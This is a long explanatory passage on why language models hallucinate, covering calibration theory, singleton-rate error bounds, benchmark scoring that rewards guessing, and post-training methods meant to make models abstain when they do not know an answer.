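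The evidence that training text sets the rate of hedging is good, but the evidence for the reversal in the Chinese model is weaker. It comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. They counted keywords, which is a crude measure, and the largest model had only 1.56 billion parameters. The experiment also does not fully support their conclusion that saying "I don't know" needs explicit training such as reinforcement learning, because they did not try to draw out the behaviour by other means, such as examples in the prompt.

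### In what sense a model "cannot" represent not knowing

The claim that a language model cannot represent not knowing is true of its output format. The softmax always produces probabilities that sum to one, so it cannot give a partial forecast or withhold one. Equal scores for every token come closest, but they are also a forecast. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, they give "the" the same 0.001% probability as the rarest word fragment, for a loss of 11.5 nats. A model that has learned anything about English will have a lower loss than that, even when it does not know the answer.

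The claim that next-token training does not teach "I don't know" is false if it means that models cannot produce the words. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, tested four pretrained models, and each refused between 18% and 29% of questions that had an answer. But in a separate test with questions about things that do not exist, which the models should have refused, the same four went along with the false premise 73% to 99% of the time.

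The context can also make "I don't know" more likely. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) does this with a handful of examples in the prompt. When a model named the basketball player Klay Thompson as a child of Bill Clinton, the researchers took this as a sign that it had not learned who Clinton's children are. They added the question to the prompt with the answer "Don't know", and included equal numbers of such failures and questions the model had answered correctly. The prompt then resembles a text whose author admits ignorance on just the questions the model gets wrong, and a good continuation has to do the same. This works only to the extent that the model can tell which questions those are.

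It remains possible that a model cannot record its own ignorance, even internally. The training loss depends only on the output, so it neither requires such a record nor prevents one from forming. Chen and colleagues' perplexity results show that a model can treat real and invented events differently without expressing any doubt about the invented ones. But perplexity measures how unusual a piece of text is, which is different from whether the model knows an answer. Researchers investigate the question empirically by examining models' internal activations.

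### Is predicting one token at a time to blame?

One might object that the birthday problem comes from writing left to right. Once a model has written "Adam Kalai was born on", it can hardly continue with "I don't know", so perhaps it merely started the wrong sentence. Kalai and colleagues reply that the fault lies in fitting the distribution of text, however the model produces the text. Any distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-token distributions:

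P(whole text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The birthday calculation treated each reply as a single unit, so a model that produced complete replies in one go would also do best by giving "I don't know" a probability of 1%. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the text people write very poorly.

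Diffusion language models offer a partial test of this argument. They start with a blank or masked text of a fixed length and fill it in over many passes, not necessarily from left to right. Guo and Tan compared two of them with similar conventional models. Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were the closest match, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. Of the factual questions each model attempted, Dream got 92.5% wrong and Qwen 89.1%. The gap was wider in the other pair, where LLaDA-8B got 95.1% wrong and LLaMA-3-8B 85.9%.

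Dropping the left-to-right order evidently does not eliminate hallucination, but the comparison can't show that order makes no difference. Training methods for diffusion models are less mature, these models had not been trained to fill in such long texts, and LLaDA still worked mostly from left to right under Guo and Tan's settings. Neither diffusion model could revise a token after filling it in, so an early mistake could still lead to more mistakes.

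Kalai and colleagues also limit their argument to statistics, "ignoring computation". In practice, a model has to choose each token with limited computation and then build on it, so the order in which it writes does matter.

### How a guess becomes a premise

A model that doesn't know a woman's birthday spreads its probability thinly over 365 dates, but the software has to draw one. If it draws 8 April, the text reads "She was born on 8 April", and nothing in it shows that the date had a probability of 0.27%. If the next sentence is about her star sign, the model will give nearly all its probability to Aries. The entropy of its predictions falls from almost the maximum at the date to nearly zero a few words later.

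*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which leave out what the expert was told. The model correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, and it also learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random and predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because every box opened in the records did, but the chance is still only 50%.

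The error is to treat the model's own choice as evidence about the world. An expert's choice is evidence, because the expert knew something. In the language of causal inference, the model should treat its own choice as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities of the two arrangements as they were:

P(prize in box 1, given that the expert opened box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1, given that the model opened box 1) = 1/2

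Pretraining text does little to teach a model this difference, because the model wrote none of it. A model could in principle infer from the context that "8 April" had been improbable. But an improbable detail in human writing usually means that the author had information the model lacked, so training teaches the model to accept the detail and continue from it.

Experiments confirm that models build on their own mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime or whether a chain of flights connects two cities. Over 95% of the time, the models answered "Yes" or "No" before any reasoning, and GPT-4 was right on only 17% of the questions. The models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. After denying that 9,677 is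 prime, GPT-4 wrote that it equals 13 × 745, yet in a separate session it said that 13 is not a factor. When asked about their false claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

The right answer to these follow-up questions was always "No", so a model biased towards "No" would have scored well on them. That could explain the results on primes, where the original mistake was also a "No", but it can't explain the results on flights, where the models had first said "Yes". When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step before answering, errors fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights, so much of the problem had come from committing to an answer too early.

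A well-known argument by Yann LeCun treats such failures as errors accumulating at a constant rate. If each step is right with probability p, a run of n steps is right with probability p to the power n, so a model with 99% accuracy per step has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that the error rate itself goes up. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. They planted wrong totals in the history to vary how many mistakes a model appeared to have made. More mistakes led to lower accuracy at turn 100, even though the list was in the prompt throughout. Very large models were nearly perfect with a clean history but still got worse with a flawed one. Models that reason at length before each answer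 did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong.

The task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only had to go up by one each time stayed accurate where Sinha and colleagues' running total failed.

Those tests use arithmetic, whereas *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines factual claims in long answers. An unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported too, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the two factors gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model's unsupported claims were therefore more clustered, but it was less likely to make one in either situation. These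 figures don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable.

Chakrabarti found that entropy rose at the first unsupported claim in an answer and lost half of that rise within a single token, while the gap between the model's probabilities and those of a stronger model took three to five tokens to shrink by half. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, was about 30% lower on later unsupported claims in a series than on the first. A warning system that relies on a model's uncertainty therefore has its best chance of catching the first unsupported claim, and may miss later claims that depend on it.

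A model may be able to correct a mistake and still not do so. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning corrected errors 64.5% less often, on average, when the errors were in their own answers. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Tsui attributes the gap to post-training examples. In several popular collections, the typical example contains no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example in collections of worked reasoning contains dozens.

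However, models catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. When Tsui attributed models' natural errors to a user, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. That is far below the 67% and 87% in Zhang and colleagues' study, where each follow-up question singled out one simple claim. Some of the missed errors may have been too hard to spot in a long answer, and others may reflect ignorance, which a prompt to reconsider cannot fix.

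## How many errors does pretraining lead to, even on error-free text?

A base model that has not learned someone's birthday will usually invent one. Its overall error rate therefore depends on how many of the facts in its output it had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to derive a minimum error rate for models trained on text in which every statement is true. They expect models trained on real text to make more errors.

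The argument compares writing answers with judging them. To write only valid answers, a model must in some way separate valid answers from errors. If the training text doesn't give it a way to tell them apart, some of its answers will be wrong.

### Using a language model as a judge

Every plausible response to a prompt is either valid or an error. If the prompt asks for a person's birthday in a fixed format, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and the errors are the other 364 dates. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to errors, averaged over prompts.

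Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Each test case is a prompt with one response, which the judge has to label as valid or as an error. In half of the cases, the response comes from the training distribution, so it is valid. In the other half, it is an error chosen uniformly at random.

Any language model can serve as the judge, because it gives every response a probability. For birthdays, we label a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then connects the two tasks:

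error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid misclassification rate) − (number of valid responses / number of errors) − δ

For birthdays, the ratio of valid responses to errors is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If prompts differ, the theorem uses the largest number of valid responses and the smallest number of errors. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own responses lie above the threshold and how often responses in the training distribution do.

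The table applies the theorem to the earlier example of a birthday the model has not learned, as if it were the only prompt. As before, authors give the date 99% of the time.

| Model's output | 2 × misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% "I don't know", the rest spread evenly over the dates | 99% | 0 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| 90% "I don't know", the rest spread evenly | 99% | 89% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
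| Always "I don't know" | 99% | 99% | None | 0% |
| 1% "I don't know", 99% on one wrong date | 99.3% | 99% | None | 99% |

In the first row, each date gets 0.271%, just under the threshold of 0.275%, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up 49.5% of the test cases, and doubling that gives 99%. The theorem provides only a minimum, so a model's error rate can be far above its bound, as the last row shows.

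The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/364 in the model's output but only half of 1/364 in the Is-It-Valid test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid responses that have little probability in the model's output. Suppose these make up 99% of the training distribution. If δ is zero, 99% of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. At most two of the responses there are valid, each with a probability of no more than 1/364, so nearly all of that 99% must be errors.

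### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Suppose responses above the threshold make up 30% of a model's output but only 20% of the training distribution, so δ is 10 percentage points. We could lower the model's loss by multiplying the probabilities of all these responses by a factor slightly below one, then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to one. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor has magnitude δ when the factor is one. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, as with calibration on next tokens.

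The requirement is weak because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that gives every possible text the same probability meets it. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This support is only indirect, because choosing among the letters A to D is much simpler than writing a free answer.

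### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 doesn't determine the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues work it out for facts that follow no pattern. Their arbitrary-facts model uses the same setting as the birthday example, except that the frequency of "I don't know" can vary from prompt to prompt. The training data can contain many such abstentions, and they count as valid. Some prompts, such as Einstein's birthday, come up often, while others may come up only once, in an obituary.

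A singleton is a prompt that appears exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. For example, a training set might contain ten birthday statements: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two people known only from their obituaries. Its singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

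This rate estimates how much the training data has missed. The missing mass, which is the chance that the next example will be something new, is roughly equal to the share of examples that have occurred exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we hide one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it concerns someone the other nine do not mention. An eleventh statement would be in nearly the same position, so the chance that it concerns someone new is also about 20%. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the estimate improves as the sample grows.

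A model can only guess the birthdays of people who weren't in its training data. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues imagine that these birthdays are picked after training ends. This makes no difference to the model, which never saw them, and it shows that no training method could help. A random guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365. A calibrated model can't avoid these errors by abstaining, because it has to answer about as often as the people who wrote its training text did.

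Theorem 2 puts these steps together. For N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (smallest number of errors) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated algorithm that comes close to this minimum. It memorizes every answer in the training data. For any other prompt, it says "I don't know" as often as authors do and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate is no higher than

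singleton rate − singleton rate / (largest number of errors + 1) + 13 / √N

The next table uses a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero.

| Training examples | Subtracted for sampling, in percentage points | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the memorizing algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
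| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative, because the proof has to allow for chance. The singleton rate may overestimate the missing mass, and a model may happen to guess well, especially if a few unseen facts make up much of the missing mass. Both effects average out over many examples. The memorizing algorithm would be wrong close to 20% of the time in every row of the table, so the weaker bound doesn't mean that models trained on less data make fewer errors.

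The theorem extends an earlier result that did not include prompts or abstentions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates that result with posts about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it writes about. The earlier bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. This hardly matters for lunches, because far more possible statements about them are false than true. For birthdays, however, it would subtract 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and leave no useful bound. The corresponding term in Theorem 2 is half a percentage point.

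### Errors with other causes

When a question has several valid answers, spreading probability among them does not add to the error rate. A model that gives each of the four Beatles a 25% probability is always right when asked to name a Beatle, and wrong 75% of the time when asked which one was born first. The entropy is the same in both cases. The error rate differs, but only because someone has already decided which responses are valid.

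The framework doesn't cover underspecified questions because its definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones. They suggest that extending the framework to include hidden context would connect it with aleatoric uncertainty.

Singletons also fail to explain some well-known errors. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as we would expect, since training data repeats capitals many times. Yet models are notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, even though real titles also tend to appear in many places, such as personal web pages, CVs and reference lists. These errors don't contradict a lower bound, but they need another explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the mismatch in *Evaluating large language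 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

A model can also make errors because it is the wrong kind of model for the task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of ..." with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model gives "her" the same probability in each. If that probability is 70%, the model is wrong 30% of the time about the woman and 70% of the time about the man. Whatever the probability, the average error rate is 50%, and more training text would not reduce it. Theorem 1 covers such errors because they raise the misclassification rate, but they don't depend on the singleton rate.

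Letter counting is a modern example. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. DeepSeek-V3's error came from how it handled the word, which it receives as a few tokens instead of separate letters.

### The dispute over inevitability

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise say "I don't know". A model that only repeats random passages from its error-free training data would make no errors either. Neither system is calibrated. The model that repeats passages never states facts that are missing from its training data. If 20% of new text states such facts, the model's δ is 20 percentage points, which cancels the bound. The model also fits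 language very badly, because it gives new text a probability of zero, which makes its cross-entropy loss infinite.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, because pretraining lowers the loss, which keeps the calibration error δ small. Later training can reduce errors by giving up some calibration, although most tests of language models reward guessing.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make a broader claim in their 2024 paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. OpenAI, summarizing the work by Kalai and colleagues, writes that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Some problems, such as breaking a strong cipher, are too hard for any practical algorithm, so a system will get some questions wrong if it has to answer all of them, but it can avoid those errors if it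 is allowed to decline. Kalai and Vempala also deny that hallucination is inevitable, despite the title of their paper.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find within Kalai and Vempala's framework that giving up calibration helps only if the model never goes beyond its training data. Suppose that at most one in 1,000 of the statements missing from the data is true, and that nothing in the data makes one of them more likely than another. Any new statement the model produces is then false with a probability of at least 99.9%, however well calibrated the model is. The database example is consistent with this, since that system never produces a new statement of fact. For an arbitrary fact outside the data, a model can only stay silent, abstain or almost certainly get it wrong.

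Assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption would make discovery practically impossible for any learning algorithm. Yet AI models have made discoveries, including a contribution to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If each frontier statement a model proposes has a 50% chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery. If the chance is 90%, it will produce one for every nine discoveries.

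They then trained models from two families on data with different singleton rates. One task was to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and the other was to propose changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The test answers were newer than the models' pretraining data. A higher singleton rate consistently increased the number of exact matches, and differences in how varied the training data was could not explain the effect. The original theory leaves out this benefit of facts that appear only once, and a developer who removed them to reduce hallucination might also make the model worse at discovery.

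### Testing the prediction about singletons

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether more singletons lead to more false statements. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often records were repeated. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and they counted a record as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true ones.

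As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The increase was predicted, but the slope is half what we would expect from calibrated models. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate, which allows for fewer errors. The popular reading of the theorem, that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% of answers are false, therefore holds only if the model is calibrated.

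They also fine-tuned four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models fine-tuned on biographies with lower singleton rates tended to hallucinate less.

A second experiment changed the calibration and kept the singleton rate fixed. On data with a singleton rate of about 28%, Miao and Kearns trained the smallest T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and hallucinations fell by about 40%. This fits the theory, in which reducing errors requires some miscalibration.

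However, the model had not learned more. It completed a given person's biography about as well as before the change, while a model with ordinary training slowly kept improving. Miao and Kearns think the repetition made the first model concentrate on facts it had already learned well. They warn that such a model may output the repeated facts too often.

In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucinations, while repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. The theorem cannot predict this difference, because a larger δ lowers the minimum error rate but doesn't ensure that a model gets any closer to that minimum.

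Kalai and colleagues say these results largely corroborate the relationship. Miao and Kearns's paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", apparently Kalai and Vempala. The results support the trend more than the formula. With 10,000 examples, Theorem 2 subtracts 90 percentage points for sampling alone, so it guarantees almost nothing. The 2023 version subtracts only 7 points, but Miao and Kearns used it as a guide and did not check the inequality strictly. A direct test would need a count of singletons in a large model's pretraining corpus and the model's error rate on the same kinds of fact before any post-training.

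## Can later training make a model abstain when it should?

A base model that has not learned someone's birthday outputs "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. Post-training can change how often it does so. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example conversations. Developers now choose how often the examples contain "I don't know", and after which questions. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model generates several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

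Reinforcement learning has no text to match, so "I don't know" becomes a choice with a payoff. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the model's best answer has a probability c of being right. Then

expected score for answering = c

expected score for abstaining = 0

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one answer in a finite list must have some chance of being right. The best probability for "I don't know" is therefore zero, whereas in the earlier pretraining example it was 1%, because authors wrote it 1% of the time. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better on average than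 abstaining when the search finds nothing.

### What the benchmarks reward

Developers can train with a grader that gives credit for abstaining. But Kalai and colleagues argue that public benchmarks still make models more likely to guess, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and which models to release. In mid-2025 they examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards.

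Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They included multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics problems, the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, which accepts a software fix only if it passes the tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

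Kalai and colleagues also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions unchanged, then asked them again with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model | Told to guess? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
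| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only a tenth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

The third row suggests that GPT-5-mini's abstentions were mostly sensible. When told to guess, it answered a further 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously left unanswered, compared with 43% of those it had originally answered. Post-training can evidently produce a model that abstains mainly when it would have been wrong, and that stops abstaining when told to guess.

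It is harder to establish how strongly the benchmarks shape training, because the survey covers how they score answers, not how developers train models. GPT-5-mini shows that a company will sometimes accept lower accuracy in a model it releases in exchange for fewer errors.

### A price for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one. Some school and university exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores 0, then

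expected score for answering = c − (1 − c) × L

This is positive when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set t equal to L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, a threshold of 75% requires 3, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. (The first version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points by answering. At 70%, it loses an average of 0.20 points.

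A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, then, as before, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues add the step of stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. Models can't adjust to a hidden penalty, so a cautious model does best on some tests and a bold one on others. If the penalty were stated, a single model could do best on all of them by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. They acknowledge the drawback that real users seldom state a threshold.

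The rule depends on c, the chance that the answer is right, which a model cannot get directly from its token probabilities. A model that gives each of the Beatles 25% should answer "Name one of the Beatles" however large the penalty for a wrong answer, because c is 100%. Given the same probabilities for "Which Beatle was born first?", it should abstain under a penalty of 1, because c is 25%. A confidence target therefore rewards a model for distinguishing ambiguity from ignorance, but only where the difference affects whether it should answer. It gives the same score to "I don't know" as to a request to clarify the question.

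In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four leading models. As a simple safeguard, they had each model answer each SimpleQA question twice, check whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. The table shows average scores without and with this safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, penalty not mentioned | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
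| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but improved its score when wrong answers carried a stated penalty. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by always answering "I don't know".

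### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Right-or-wrong grading also changes what a model's probabilities mean. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports a 40% chance that Ringo was born first and 20% for each of the others. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly those figures. Its expected score under right-or-wrong grading is

0.4 × P(Ringo) + 0.2 × (1 − P(Ringo))

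The score keeps rising until P(Ringo) reaches 100%, so a model that maximized it would always answer "Ringo", and its output would not show that this answer has a 60% chance of being wrong.

The best-known illustration is GPT-4. In plots that OpenAI published in 2023, its good calibration on multiple-choice questions declined after reinforcement learning.

The confidence a model states in words has been no more reliable. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models had a calibration error above 70% in mid-2025. None had an accuracy above 30%, so most of that error must have been overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination, because a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect score.

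Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration. One way is to have the model state a confidence q with each answer, and to subtract a penalty for the squared distance between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

expected reward = c − [ c × (1 − q)² + (1 − c) × q² ]

The average reward is highest when q, the model's stated confidence, equals c, its chance of being right. A model with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.06 on average if it says 25%, and loses 0.36 if it says 90%. At the best q, the average reward is c², so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and others (2025), as work on training models to reason about their uncertainty. They add that stated probabilities can sound unnatural in conversation, such as giving a birthday with a certainty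 of 1/365.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, adopted a related scoring rule in November 2026 for its index of models that make decisions. Right answers score between 50 and 100 and wrong ones between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence in its top answer. The leading models scored 73.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

A more direct way to teach abstention is by example. Developers ask the model many questions they know the answers to and record which ones it gets wrong. They then fine-tune it on the same questions, with "I don't know" as the target wherever it failed. The phrase now reflects what the model knows, rather than what an author knew, as it does in ordinary text. The loss is therefore lowest when the model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

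This works only if something inside the model differs between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't. Suppose it fails on half of them. If nothing distinguishes the failures, the best it can do is to give "I don't know" a probability of 50% every time. If something does, it can move towards 100% on the failures and 0% on the rest. (Researchers are also studying the internal components behind this choice, as in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026).)

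The examples also fit only one model at a particular stage of its training. If the model later learns more facts, the same examples would teach it to decline questions it can answer. Examples can also have the opposite fault of giving answers the model doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding by Gekhman and others that fine-tuning on new facts can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later. One plausible reason is that such examples reward a model for stating things it had not learned.

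In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how each stage of post-training affects abstention. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. In one, a dog owner asks how much Prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Others have false premises, are matters of taste, or can't be answered by anyone yet. The reason to abstain nearly always lies in the question itself. Only one of the six categories, questions about events after a model's training, depends on what the model has had a chance to learn. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether models notice bad questions than of whether they admit ignorance.

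In the open Tülu 3 models, which start from a Llama base model, supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences raised abstention in most categories. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples contained too few such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then lowered abstention. We would expect this, since a model gains no reward by abstaining when every training problem has an answer.

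Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model did abstain, ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a medical dataset. A language model scored the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Training a model to reason at length may make it less likely to abstain when a question cannot be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. When the researchers deleted the background information from some problems, the models often invented the missing numbers. Giving one of the models more room to reason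 raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

The researchers suspect that rewards for definite answers are the cause. Such rewards can't be the direct cause in these two models, which learned to reason by imitating written examples, though they may have picked up the habit of answering definitely from those examples. Both models date from early 2025, and OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent effect when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

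Models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether the reasoning noted that information was missing, and separately checked whether the final answer was an abstention. Before any special training, leading models abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions with missing information.

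They next trained two open models with ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture that included such questions. This training helped a good deal, but the models still didn't always abstain when they noticed a problem with a question.

| Model | Abstained before | Abstained after | Noted missing information after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 52.7% | 64.7% |

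The Qwen model's responses pointed out the problem but still gave an answer on at least 14% of the questions, and the DeepSeek model's did so on at least 12%. Learning to recognize a problem is evidently separate from learning to abstain because of it.

Gu and colleagues therefore trained models to decide whether a question is answerable before replying. Each response begins with a block that ends in "answerable" or "unanswerable". After "unanswerable", the model has to stop reasoning and abstain. Supervised examples teach the format, and reinforcement learning then rewards the right format, agreement between the verdict and the final reply, and the right outcome. After this training, the models abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where they had detected missing information, a figure that excludes the cases where they failed to detect it.

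The part of the reward that depends on the outcome is revealing:

| | Model abstains | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | 1 | – | 0 |
| Question is complete | −1 | 1 | 0 |

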